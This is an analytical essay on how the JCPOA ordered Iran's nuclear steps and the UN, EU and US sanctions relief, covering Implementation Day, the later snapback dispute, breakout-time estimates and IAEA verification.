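Obama credited pressure, saying in a press conference published by the White House (2015) that sanctions had "helped to cripple the Iranian economy". Khamenei disputed this in March, claiming that Iran had managed to "neutralize the so-called crippling sanctions", according to The Iran Primer's *Khamenei on Nowruz*. Yet he also said that the talks were "mainly aimed at lifting sanctions", according to Financial Tribune's *Leader Specifies Key Terms of Nuclear Accord*. Pressure probably explains why Iran bargained. It is a weaker explanation of why Iran agreed to take nuclear steps before getting relief, because a government in a hurry for relief would prefer to get it when the deal was signed.

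In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) used the Iran talks to argue that coercion depends on believable assurances as well as believable threats, because the target has to think the punishment will stop if it complies. In the terms of the model, harsher sanctions raised B, the value of relief to Iran, but did not raise p. Without some assurance that relief would follow, more pressure would not have given Iran a reason to go first.

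Domestic politics mostly discouraged Iran from going first, which Rouhani would have found the hardest part of the deal to sell. The hardline newspaper Kayhan summed up the framework as "Nuclear program goes, Sanctions stay", and Zarif had to defend it on television within two days. US officials on the April press call thought that some Iranians had made money from the sanctions through the black market, while much of the public wanted to afford things again. Those public hopes gave Rouhani a reason to want a deal, but he also had to answer hardline critics, so he had reason to insist on words like "terminate" and "simultaneously".

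Three months before the final text existed, Zarif accepted that verification would come before US relief, so confidence in the drafting can't have been the original reason either. The finished text didn't satisfy Khamenei, who was still objecting in September that the partners meant to suspend sanctions and keep the sanctions framework, according to Al-Monitor's *Khamenei says sanctions must be removed, not suspended* (2015). The early legal acts probably made the order easier to tolerate.

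The alternatives seem to have mattered more. Iran's negotiating partners were never likely to accept relief at signature, and their first preference would have kept oil and banking sanctions in place for years. Under the block, Iran could earn most of the relief in months by working quickly. Middle East Eye reported that Iran's negotiators were also worried about the next US administration and wanted the new Security Council resolution passed before 2017. Small rounds limit the loss from any one betrayal, but they take time, and the government that made the promise may lose office before the last round. The simple model leaves out this risk. Iran finished its first steps with a year of Obama's term left.

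## Writing the order into law

The parties had agreed that verified nuclear steps would come first and that most of the sanctions relief would follow at once. Their lawyers had to put this order into effect under UN, EU and US law without giving anyone a chance to renegotiate after Iran had done its part. They set out the sequence in a six-page implementation plan, which the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, publishes as *Annex V*.

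### The five dates

The plan names five days. Implementation Day depended only on an IAEA report. Transition Day was to come after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA reached its "Broader Conclusion", a formal finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities.

| Day | Trigger | Planned date | Actual date | Iran's duties | Partners' duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | End of the negotiations | 30 June 2015 | 14 July 2015 | Endorse the deal and start arranging new inspection measures with the IAEA | Endorse the deal and send a draft resolution to the Security Council |
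| Adoption Day | 90 days after the Security Council endorses the deal, or earlier if all agree | 18 October 2015 | 18 October 2015 | Notify the IAEA that it will accept wider inspections from Implementation Day, and complete agreed work on past issues | Adopt EU legislation and issue US waivers, both to take effect later |
| Implementation Day | IAEA verifies the steps in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11 | None fixed | 16 January 2016 | Complete those steps | Give the first round of UN, EU and US relief |
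| Transition Day | Eight years after Adoption Day or the Broader Conclusion, whichever is earlier | 18 October 2023 at the latest | 18 October 2023, carried out only in part | Seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | Lift most remaining EU measures and seek repeal of US statutes |
| Termination Day | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless the old UN sanctions have returned | 18 October 2025 | Disputed | None listed | Close the Iran file at the Security Council and end the last EU measures |

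On Adoption Day, the law firm Steptoe expected Implementation Day in spring or summer 2016. Iran reached it in January, months earlier than the CIA and the US Energy Department had estimated, according to a New York Times report quoted in *United States Achieves Progress in Iran Relations* (2016).

The timing of Implementation Day depended on when Iran completed its nuclear steps, but the deal's last two dates, Transition Day and Termination Day, were counted from Adoption Day. They would arrive on schedule whether or not Iran was keeping its limits, unless a government acted to stop them.

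### Laws that waited for a report

The UN part was the most automatic. The Security Council adopted *Resolution 2231 (2015)* on 20 July 2015, before Iran had dismantled anything. It asked the IAEA to report as soon as the agency had verified the steps in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11 (paragraph 5), and decided that seven earlier resolutions on Iran would end "upon receipt" of that report (paragraph 7).

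This removed the need for another vote, which would have been a serious risk for Iran. If ending the sanctions had required a new resolution in January 2016, any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it after Iran had shipped out its uranium. Once the July resolution had passed, a government that changed its mind would have needed a new resolution to keep the old sanctions, and the other permanent members could have vetoed that.

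The old UN sanctions restricted some of the trade Iran needed to complete the first steps toward lifting them, such as sending enriched uranium abroad in return for natural uranium. In paragraph 21, the Security Council therefore exempted this exchange immediately, along with work on two Fordow cascades and the modernisation of the Arak reactor. Governments carrying out these activities had to notify the Council's sanctions committee ten days ahead. The committee could approve other transfers for the listed steps case by case.

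The EU relied on the difference between a law being in force and a law applying. On 18 October 2015 its member governments, acting through the Council of the European Union, adopted legislation to lift their sanctions. According to the Council's *Information concerning the date of application of Council Regulation (EU) 2015/1861* (2016), the two regulations entered into force the next day. They had no practical effect yet, because under Article 2 of *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1863* (2015) the new rules would apply only from the date on which the Council "noted" that the IAEA had presented its report to its own board and to the Security Council.

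In Washington, the Secretary of State issued waivers on the same day in October. The State Department's *Contingent Waiver of Certain Sanctions* (2015) lists provisions of four statutes, the oldest from 1996. For most of them, the department formally found that waiving the sanctions was "vital" to US national security. The waivers mainly covered transactions by non-US persons and excluded dealings with anyone still on the main US blacklist. They would take effect when the Secretary of State confirmed the IAEA's finding on paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11. In *Preparing for Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Obama (2015) ordered four departments to prepare the rest of the American relief, including the end of several executive orders, to take effect on the same condition.

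By mid-October, Iran could read the laws that would grant it sanctions relief, though it had not yet done most of the dismantling. All three sets of laws referred to the same eleven numbered paragraphs, so no government could easily add its own demands later.

The UN, EU and US arrangements still left different amounts of discretion. The UN sanctions ended when the Security Council received the IAEA's report. EU ministers had to adopt one more decision, but only to record that the report existed. The US Secretary of State had to confirm Iran's performance personally, and could have stopped the deal by refusing to sign, even if the IAEA's report was favourable. Iran's protection against this was mostly political, since a refusal would have put the United States openly at odds with the inspectors and its own allies.

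### Terminate, suspend, cease to apply

At Lausanne the two sides argued over whether sanctions would end or only pause. In the final text they used different verbs for different laws.

The negotiators chose "terminated", the strongest word available, for the UN sanctions. This gave Iran the annulment of the old resolutions, which Rouhani had listed among its objectives. They also let Iran's partners restore the sanctions if Iran seriously failed to meet its commitments.

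The EU had to change both a Council Decision, which sets the policy that member governments must follow, and a regulation, which turns that policy into rules that bind companies and banks directly. Under Annex V, the EU would "terminate" the main economic provisions of the regulation but only "suspend" the matching provisions of the Decision. It would also remove blacklisted names from the regulation's lists but only suspend the measures against them in the Decision. Paragraph 19 of the deal's main text mentions only the termination of the regulation.

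The split seems to have protected both sides. A European bank checking the regulation would find the prohibition gone, which was a clearer signal than a pause. The governments kept the policy basis for sanctions and wrote in the preamble to their October decision that they could reintroduce sanctions for "significant non-performance". A British government notice to firms, *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2016), described the EU's sanctions as terminated but "in some cases only suspended".

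The United States promised to "cease the application" of its sanctions statutes, which meant that the executive waived them but they remained law. Obama could end executive orders himself, so for those the parties wrote "terminate". Only Congress could repeal the statutes, and Annex V postponed any attempt at repeal until Transition Day, when the administration would "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate".

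By waiving the statutory sanctions instead of repealing them, the administration avoided having to win a repeal vote in 2015 and kept the sanctions ready for use. Iran bore the risk that a later president would bring them back without asking Congress, as President Trump did in 2018.

Iran had a similar arrangement. It agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally from Implementation Day and to "seek" ratification at Transition Day, consistent with the role of its parliament. Each government would start with a step it could take alone and, up to eight years later, ask its legislature to make the change permanent. Neither promised that its legislature would agree. The exchange was fair in form, but the first years mattered more to Iran, which had already given up most of its enriched uranium.

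### Which steps were gates

Annex V lists Iran's nuclear measures in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.12. Iran had to complete the first eleven before it received sanctions relief. For the twelfth, it had a year from Implementation Day to finish clearing equipment from Fordow.

Iran had to remove some equipment before sanctions relief and other equipment from the same rooms of the plant afterward. The deal's technical annex, which the EEAS also publishes, required Iran to remove the surplus centrifuges, the pipework that carries uranium gas and the frequency inverters (which control the centrifuges' speed) before relief. Iran would "subsequently" remove electrical cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps and the blocks on which the centrifuges stood.

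The annex gives no reason for the division, but the engineering suggests one. A hall without centrifuges or gas pipework cannot enrich uranium, so leaving the cables for later did little to shorten breakout time. Requiring their removal before sanctions relief would have let slow, low-value work hold up the whole exchange and given anyone opposed to relief a trivial reason for delay. The remaining equipment would still have helped Iran reinstall the centrifuges more quickly, which is presumably why the partners wanted it out within a year.

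Iran met the deadline with a day to spare. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* confirmed that inspectors had verified the work on 15 January 2017. By then Iran had been receiving relief for a year, so the prospect of keeping it seems to have been enough incentive for a small step.

The parties also did not make sanctions relief depend on a satisfactory answer to a much larger question, Iran's past nuclear activities. Iran had to complete agreed work with the IAEA on those activities, but that duty was part of Adoption Day. Rockwood (2016), a former IAEA lawyer, noted that resolving all the outstanding issues was not among the formal conditions for lifting sanctions.

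The list of steps Iran had to complete before sanctions relief cites several paragraphs that contain long-term promises, such as keeping uranium out of Fordow for fifteen years. In January 2016, the IAEA could confirm only that Iran had put the required conditions in place and had begun to observe them. In practice everyone accepted this. The IAEA (2016) quoted its director general, Yukiya Amano, as saying that Iran had completed the "necessary preparatory steps". But a hostile reader could have used the text to dispute whether Iran had met the conditions for relief. Separate lists for finished actions and continuing limits would have been safer.

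### 16 January 2016

On 14 January, EU governments extended the relief under the interim agreement by only two weeks, to 28 January, according to the Council of the European Union's *Iran* (2016). The draft decision to activate the October legislation is also dated 14 January, so officials in Brussels had prepared their response before the IAEA issued its report.

Amano released the report in Vienna late on Saturday evening and sent it to the IAEA's board and the Security Council. Under paragraph 7, the seven earlier resolutions ended when the Council received the report, without a further vote. The same paragraph replaced them with a smaller set of UN restrictions on arms, missiles and nuclear trade.

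The American decision came from Vienna too, because Secretary of State John Kerry was there. In a two-sentence notice, Kerry confirmed that the IAEA had verified the steps in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11 and declared the US commitments "now in effect" (*Statement by Secretary Kerry*, 2016). He told reporters that evening that he had signed "a number of documents" to lift the sanctions under the State Department's control (*Secretary of State Kerry's Remarks on Implementation Day*). In Washington, Obama revoked the executive orders with a new one, number 13716, and the Treasury published the names it was taking off its blacklists.

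In Brussels, the EU adopted *Council Decision (CFSP) 2016/37* (2016), which has two short articles. It notes that the IAEA had presented its report that day, 16 January, and orders the October legislation to apply from that date. The EU published it the same day in a special issue of its Official Journal, as the October decision required. Mogherini and Zarif announced in a *Joint statement* (2016) that the sanctions "are lifted".

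These actions all took place on one day, but in a strict order, because the American confirmation and the European decision both cited an IAEA report that already existed. The drafting therefore achieved its main purpose, which was that Iran did not have to wait weeks between proving it had taken the nuclear steps and receiving legal relief, and that no parliament or council reopened the terms.

On 17 January the US Treasury blacklisted eleven people and companies over the purchase of parts for Iran's missiles. These sanctions fell outside the nuclear exchange, so they did not breach the deal, but they showed Iranians early on how much American sanctions law it had left in place.

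### Transition Day, October 2023

By October 2023 the United States had been out of the deal for five years and Iran had been exceeding its limits for four. The IAEA had not reached the Broader Conclusion, so the date set in the deal applied instead.

The UN restrictions lapsed. The Washington Institute, a US research group, listed three that were due to end on 18 October: a call on Iran to avoid work on missiles designed to be capable of carrying nuclear weapons, a requirement for Security Council permission to trade in certain missiles and drones with Iran, and an asset freeze on 23 people and 61 organisations. Short of snapback (the procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions), only a new resolution could have prolonged them, and the Security Council did not pass one. Davenport (2023), in *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire*, reported that 48 states instead declared their own commitment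 to countering Iran's missile activities.

The EU and Britain had to pass further legal acts to grant sanctions relief, and neither was willing to. The EU kept the sanctions it had been due to lift. Britain, by then outside the EU, kept 112 listings of its own and moved the 84 expiring UN listings into its national sanctions law, according to the FCDO's *UK Statement on Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPoA) Transition Day* (2023). The US statutes were still in place, and Iran had not ratified the Additional Protocol.

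In a joint statement published by the UK government, Britain, France and Germany called their decision to withhold the Transition Day relief "fully compliant" with the deal. They cited Iran's breaches since 2019 and the deal's dispute process, which they had started in January 2020. Annex V does not mention Iranian compliance as a condition for that relief, so their case depended on the dispute process and on the ordinary idea that one party need not keep performing when the other has stopped. Iran could make the same argument about its own conduct after the American withdrawal.

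The UN and European results differed because the UN restrictions expired unless governments agreed to keep them, while the European sanctions stayed in force unless governments agreed to repeal them. Iran's partners therefore had to honour the concession in the eight-year UN clause even though they thought they had not received what they were promised in return.

### Whether Resolution 2231 expired

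Termination Day produced a deeper disagreement, about whether the resolution had ended. In paragraph 8, the Security Council had decided that all the resolution's provisions would end ten years after Adoption Day, on 18 October 2025, and that it would then remove the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. Under paragraph 9, this termination would not occur if snapback had already restored the earlier resolutions.

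Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the deadline. A draft resolution to continue the relief failed in September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, 2025). In the European and American view, the old sanctions therefore returned when the 30 days ended in late September, and Resolution 2231 could no longer expire as planned. Under paragraph 12, snapback also cancelled paragraph 8.

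China, Iran and Russia say snapback never happened. In a *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, they told the UN Secretary-General that all the resolution's provisions "are terminated after 18 October 2025", as quoted by Iran Daily. They called the European attempt at snapback "legally and procedurally flawed", according to Saudi Gazette's *Iran, Russia, and China declare end of UN oversight* (2025). Iran announced it would no longer carry out its remaining commitments under the deal. The three states later told the IAEA that its mandate to report under the resolution had also ended.

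Both camps can accept paragraphs 8 and 9 as written, but they disagree about whether the European notification was valid. Iran's mission to the UN argues that the three governments bypassed the deal's dispute process by going straight to the Security Council, and that the Council's votes in September showed no consensus that the notification was valid. It also compares the case with 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback after leaving the deal. In Iran's account, the Council confirmed then that the United States had no standing to do so.

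The text of the resolution favours the Europeans. Under paragraph 11, a state taking part in the deal need only notify the Council of an issue that it "believes" is significant non-performance. In paragraph 10 the Council only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's own procedures first, and the Europeans say they started those procedures in 2020. The lack of consensus is a poor objection, because under paragraph 12 sanctions return unless the Council agrees to continue relief. The comparison with the US attempt in 2020 is also strained, since Britain, France and Germany had never withdrawn from the deal. Iran's better argument is that governments which withheld the relief due in 2023 should not be able to invoke the deal two years later, but the drafters did not make a state's own compliance a condition for giving notice.

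No court has settled the matter, and in practice the result depends on which governments act on which reading. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Security Council to renew the panel of experts that monitors the restored sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reported. Russia told the meeting that the Iranian nuclear item was no longer on the Council's agenda. Resolution 2231 ensured that a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but it did not give the same protection to the panel that monitors compliance with them.

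## Choosing the nuclear steps that had to come first

Sanctions relief depended on the steps listed in eleven numbered paragraphs, so the negotiators had to choose those steps carefully. A step that took years would have held up relief for as long, and one that inspectors could not see would have left the two sides arguing over whether Iran had taken it. The best steps took months, reduced the danger as soon as Iran finished them, and left something physical to count or look at.

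Some important promises failed this test. In the deal's technical annex, which USIP hosts, Iran agreed not to use computer models to simulate a nuclear explosive. Stopping such simulations leaves nothing for an inspector to examine, and the promise is not among the steps the IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016.

The main physical changes are below. The earlier figures come from the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024) and Davenport's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*.

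| | Mid-2015 | 16 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed at Natanz | Over 16,000, including about 1,000 advanced IR-2m | 5,060, all IR-1 |
| Centrifuges installed at Fordow | About 2,700 | 1,044, with no uranium on site |
| Enriched uranium | Nearly 12 tonnes in various forms | No more than 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, or the equivalent |
| Arak reactor | Unfinished, with its core vessel in place | Core vessel removed and filled with concrete |

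### Fewer centrifuges

Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, but many of these had never enriched uranium. The deal allowed 5,060 centrifuges to enrich, about half of the roughly 9,900 that had been enriching, by the Belfer Center guide's count. Removing the idle machines still mattered because Iran could have switched them on in a breakout.

The advanced machines mattered out of proportion to their number because an IR-2m was expected to do three to five times the work of an IR-1, according to the Belfer Center guide. Iran had to remove all the IR-2ms from the main plant and leave the remaining IR-1s in their existing cascades, which were not arranged to make weapon-grade uranium efficiently. The surplus machines went into Hall B at Natanz, under continuous IAEA monitoring.

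Iran kept six centrifuge cascades at Fordow, a site it had built secretly inside a mountain. It began preparing two of them, with Russia, to make stable isotopes for medicine and industry. It removed the pipework that could link cascades together from the other four. Iran could say that the site was still open, while the other parties to the deal got a simple rule to enforce, because bringing any amount of uranium into Fordow would be a breach.

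### The shipment to Russia

American negotiators could accept more centrifuges and still reach a breakout time of a year if Iran kept less uranium, as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains. They had first proposed only 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), an essay by a critic of the talks. Once they accepted more than three times that number, they needed Iran's uranium stockpile to be very small.

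According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, Iran held 8,306 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas in November 2015, enough for about seven bombs if enriched further. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, saw three ways to get rid of the surplus. Making it into reactor fuel would take two or three years. Diluting it would waste the effort of enriching it, which Salehi called irrational. Iran chose the third option, which was to exchange it.

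On 28 December 2015 a ship left Iran for Russia with more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium materials, according to Secretary of State John Kerry's statement in The Iran Primer's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal* (2015). The Iranian news agency ISNA gave a figure of 8.5 tonnes, according to The Express Tribune. The State Department described the cargo as a mixture of forms, so the higher figure may be the weight of the compounds and the lower one the weight of the uranium in them.

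Iran received about 200 tonnes of yellowcake, which is milled natural uranium. Russia supplied around 140 tonnes, according to Juneau Empire's *Russia has removed uranium from Iran*, and Kazakhstan supplied the other 60. RFE/RL reported that Norway put $6 million towards the Kazakh share and sent experts to check it.

By a rough calculation, Iran received more U-235 in this exchange than it gave up. Two hundred tonnes of yellowcake contain about 170 tonnes of uranium, including about 1.2 tonnes of U-235. Eleven tonnes of material enriched to 5% would contain only about half a tonne. But Iran lost the work it had done to separate the isotopes, and would have to start that work again with the yellowcake.

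Critics still worried about the yellowcake. By early 2017 Iran had received 210 tonnes of natural uranium and was expecting another 149, which Salehi said would leave it with 60% more uranium than before the deal. According to the Middle East Institute's *Uranium Shipments Russia Iran May Further Alarm Washington*, this reinforced fears of loopholes. The fear seems overstated for the first ten years, since Iran had few centrifuges to enrich the uranium. A large reserve would become more useful once the limits on centrifuges ended.

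The ship also carried all of Iran's uranium enriched to nearly 20% that was not already in fuel plates for the Tehran research reactor. This was a small part of the cargo, but far closer to weapon-grade than the rest. In Senate testimony titled *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015), president of the Institute for Science and International Security, had counted about 170 kilograms of it in scrap and powder and urged that nearly all of it leave Iran before sanctions relief. If Iran later needed more and could not buy it, its partners would supply it in small rounds, although the deal otherwise relied on one large exchange. Each lot would be about five kilograms, and the partners would send the next only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had turned the last one into fuel or into targets for making isotopes.

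The 300-kilogram limit was harder to keep than to reach. Albright expected 5,000 IR-1s to produce about 100 kilograms of enriched gas a month, a third of the allowance, so Iran would have to keep diluting or exporting the excess, or pause enrichment. Exceeding the limit by a few hundred kilograms would shorten the breakout time by months. After the American withdrawal, this was also the first limit Iran broke, on 1 July 2019, according to JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019).

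### The Arak core

Disabling the Arak reactor was among the last steps. On 11 January 2016 Iran's Fars news agency reported that workers had removed the reactor vessel, or calandria, and filled it with cement, but an official soon told the state agency IRNA that they had not finished, according to The Iran Primer. The IAEA confirmed the work on 16 January. Iran kept the ruined calandria in the country. It also put its natural-uranium fuel for the reactor into monitored storage and altered the fuel production line so the line could not make more.

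Filling the reactor's steel vessel with concrete was a highly visible nuclear concession. But the reactor had never run, so this step removed a future danger and did not change the uranium breakout time.

The partners agreed to help rebuild the reactor, with Iran as owner and project manager, rather than insist that Iran close the site, which would have been simpler to monitor. Under the conceptual design attached to the deal, the rebuilt reactor would make just over a kilogram of plutonium in each operating cycle of about 250 days, including about 850 grams of plutonium-239. The original reactor would have made six to eight kilograms of plutonium a year, according to the Belfer Center guide. Only about 78% of the rebuilt reactor's plutonium would be plutonium-239, which would make it somewhat harder to use in a weapon.

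The same guide defends the redesign by arguing that Iran could not easily reverse it. Once the new reactor was running and radioactive, Iran would need 18 to 30 months to make and install a different core, and outsiders would notice. The guide acknowledges that bombing a working reactor would do more environmental damage than bombing an unfinished one.

The arrangement was weaker until the new reactor ran, a period Albright thought would last at least five years. Concrete ruined one calandria but did not stop Iran from obtaining another. A Wall Street Journal article of February 2019, quoted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran Continues to Advance Nuclear Program*, asked whether Iran had already built a replacement. The question doesn't prove that it had, but the possibility of a replacement explains why the partners also wanted the old fuel under seal and the fuel line altered, since a new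 vessel would have been no use without fuel.

### The less familiar conditions

Four other conditions got less attention, though Iran had to meet them before relief too.

The limits on research kept Iran from gaining experience with advanced centrifuges at production scale. Iran dismantled two cascades it had been running at its pilot plant in Natanz, one of 164 IR-2ms and one of 164 IR-4s. It could still test a few machines with uranium, including up to ten IR-4s in a cascade, but it had to weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted streams mixed again and nobody could collect the enriched uranium. Workers also removed the rotors from an old IR-1 cascade that stayed in place and injected epoxy resin into its pipework.

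Iran also had to hold no more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, the amount the parties estimated it needed until the new Arak reactor started up. The limit would then fall to 90 tonnes. Keeping the surplus small made it harder for Iran to supply a secret reactor.

The third condition concerned rotor tubes, the thin cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect them. Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of both and declared the equipment that makes them, and inspectors counted and numbered the parts. Inspectors could then track the declared parts, but they could not tell from the inventory whether Iran had declared everything. Albright pointed out that Iran had no duty to report its past imports of special steel and carbon fibre, which inspectors could have compared with the number of rotors. The negotiators had set a condition that Iran could meet within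 months, while a full history of its centrifuge production would probably have taken much longer.

Finally, Iran notified the IAEA that it would provisionally apply the Additional Protocol from Implementation Day. Under this agreement, a state reports on more of its nuclear work, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also ask to visit places that routine inspections do not cover, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at a nuclear site. Iran had applied the protocol provisionally once before, from 2003 to 2005. Unlike the other first steps, this one required Iran only to send a letter before relief. Its partners would benefit afterwards, and only for as long as Iran kept applying the protocol.

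### How far the steps moved breakout time

The US energy secretary promised Congress that breakout time would stay at a year or more for at least ten years (Moniz, in *Testimony of Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz on the Iran Nuclear Deal*). Kerry said in January 2016 that the shipment to Russia had raised breakout time from two or three months to nine months "overnight". Iran had also been removing centrifuges over the same weeks, so the shipment may not account for the whole increase.

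The official figure is easy to check roughly. Making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, written by former US negotiator Richard Nephew shortly before the final text, assumes that an IR-1 centrifuge does about one SWU a year. At that rate, 5,060 machines need about a year. Starting with 300 kilograms of enriched gas would shorten the time a little, and inefficient cascades would lengthen it.

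Albright's institute agreed with this calculation. With collaborators at the University of Virginia, it calculated an average breakout time of 12 to 14 months under the same limits. The disagreement was over the machines in Hall B. Albright assumed that if Iran raced for a bomb, it would reinstall them, starting with the best, at two cascades a month.

| What Iran does with its stored machines | Estimated breakout time |
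|---|---|
| Leaves them in storage | About 12 months (US government); 12 to 14 months (Albright) |
| Reinstalls only IR-1s | 9 to 10 months (Albright) |
| Reinstalls the IR-2ms first | 6 to 7 months (Albright) |

The IR-2ms make so much difference because there were roughly 1,200 of them, counting those from the pilot plant, and Albright estimated that each could produce about four SWU a year. They would add 4,800 SWU to the plant's 5,060, nearly doubling its output. If they all ran from the first day, a twelve-month job would take just over six months. Because installing them would take about three months, the job would take around seven.

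On Implementation Day, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini's *Implementation Day Report* gave a range of 7 to 13 months and said that anyone claiming more than 12 months should explain why Iran would leave its IR-2m centrifuges in storage. The official figure assumed that Iran would leave them there, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016).

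The two sides gave similar estimates of how fast Iran could install centrifuges. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had told senators that reinstalling everything would take two to three years, which Albright converted to between two and just over three cascades a month. Nephew noted that Iran had installed about 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the next, or roughly two and a half to three cascades a month. A Belfer Center policy brief gave a much more alarming estimate, based on Salehi's warning that Iran could have all its dismantled machines running again within 45 days. Reinstalling some 13,000 centrifuges in that time would require more than 17 times Iran's best recorded pace.

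It is less certain that Iran could have made the IR-2ms work. It had run one cascade of them at the pilot plant but had never operated the six cascades in the main plant, and Nephew warned that centrifuges installed in haste tend to break. Seven months therefore looks like a fair estimate for a breakout that went well. The administration could have defended its number better if it had also published its assumption.

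Even a breakout time of seven months was more than double what it had been before. The Washington Institute suggested judging breakout time by whether it is long enough to detect a breach and act on it. Removing centrifuges from a monitored hall would be easy to detect, so most of the seven months would be left for a response.

### Why Iran could keep the machines

The gap between the two estimates would have disappeared if Iran had destroyed its surplus centrifuges, as Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, urged in the New York Times. Nephew replied in the Brookings article that destroying them would be "the worst thing that we could do". IR-1s break down often, and without spares Iran would have demanded factories to make new ones. Intelligence agencies would then have found it harder to tell legal production from secret production. The final deal followed this reasoning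 by barring Iran from making IR-1s while it had more than 500 spares, and the IAEA confirmed that production had stopped.

This is a good argument for storing IR-1s, but not IR-2ms. No IR-2m was still enriching uranium, so none needed a spare. Albright asked for the IR-2ms in particular to be dismantled in a way that would make them difficult or impossible to reuse.

Iran probably stored these centrifuges instead of destroying them because it planned to use them later. It had negotiated a confidential enrichment plan with its partners, which the Associated Press obtained in 2016. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, which published the plan's contents, Iran would from year 11 "retrieve IR-2m and/or IR-4 centrifuges from storage" and use them to replace its IR-1s. Destroying them would have meant renegotiating that part of the deal. Storage also made it less risky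 for Iran to go first, since it could reinstall the machines if sanctions relief never came.

Letting Iran store its centrifuges became riskier as its technology improved. When governments discussed reviving the deal, JINSA objected in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022) that the original terms would let Iran store the advanced centrifuges it had developed since 2019, and so redeploy them quickly.

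### What the list left for later

Rebuilding the Arak reactor and ratifying the Additional Protocol would have taken too long to be conditions for sanctions relief. The largest issue the parties postponed was the growth of Iran's enrichment programme after the first decade. Before relief, Iran only had to give the IAEA its long-term enrichment plan.

Under that plan, Iran would start making parts for its two most advanced centrifuge models after year eight. In years 11 to 13, it would install between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that breakout time would fall to four months by the end of year 13, rather than the six it had earlier expected. The limits on enrichment level and stockpile would end after year 15, and Albright thought breakout could then take only days. The Belfer Center guide includes different estimates from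 its contributors for year 15. Some expected breakout time to return to two or three months, and others expected a few weeks.

Albright feared that the United States would have less leverage by then, as had happened with North Korea ten years after a 1994 agreement. The Belfer guide answered that without a deal, Iran could have reached a breakout time of weeks or days much sooner. Both points can be true, because shipping out uranium and emptying centrifuge halls in 2015 gave the other parties to the deal time, but no step Iran took that year could have stopped it from building new centrifuges in 2030.

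## Checking that the steps were done

Sanctions relief depended on a report that both sides had to accept, so the parties needed someone else to write it. They chose the IAEA, which Amano said "is not a party to the agreement" (*IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Delivers Keynote Lecture*). The Security Council asked the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments. On 25 August 2015 the agency's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it, authorised the work as long as funds were available. *Verification in Iran* (Hibbs and Persbo, 2015) pointed out that the agency would also be using its own legal authority, from Iran's existing safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its inspectors already carried out most of the tasks routinely.

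The IAEA only had to confirm whether Iran had taken the listed actions, not judge Iran's intentions or decide whether sanctions should end. This protected both sides. If Washington had done the checking, it could have found fault to avoid lifting sanctions, or overlooked a failure because it wanted the deal to succeed. Khamenei distrusted the IAEA too, but an inspector has less room for bias when counting centrifuges than when deciding whether a country is trustworthy.

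The agency was not wholly independent of the governments that would act on its report. The IAEA put the cost of its work under the deal at €9.2 million a year, and in 2016 voluntary contributions covered all of it. The parties also kept the power to interpret the deal's limits through the Joint Commission, where all the deal's participants made decisions by consensus, usually in private.

### Three findings in the January report

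The IAEA's five-page report of 16 January 2016 (GOV/INF/2016/1) contains 40 separate findings under eleven headings, one for each paragraph of the list. Nearly all the findings cite the paragraph of the deal's technical annex that contains the matching promise, so a reader can compare the two. Three of the physical steps show how this worked.

In paragraph 27, Iran promised to keep no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant, in no more than 30 cascades, arranged as they had been when the parties concluded the deal. The IAEA confirmed both numbers and the arrangement. The cascades averaged about 169 machines each, so inspectors could check them one at a time. The inspectors already knew the plant well from two years of daily visits under the interim agreement.

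Paragraph 29, which emptywheel's *Implementation Day Full Description from JCPOA Text* (2016) reproduces, required Iran to move the surplus machines to Hall B "under IAEA continuous monitoring". The agency confirmed that they were there, including all the IR-2ms. The same paragraph let Iran take out IR-1s to replace broken ones, one for one, so the store could not simply be locked and left. In September 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had withdrawn 96 for this purpose. Inspectors could compare the withdrawals with the number of machines in the plant, which was still 5,060.

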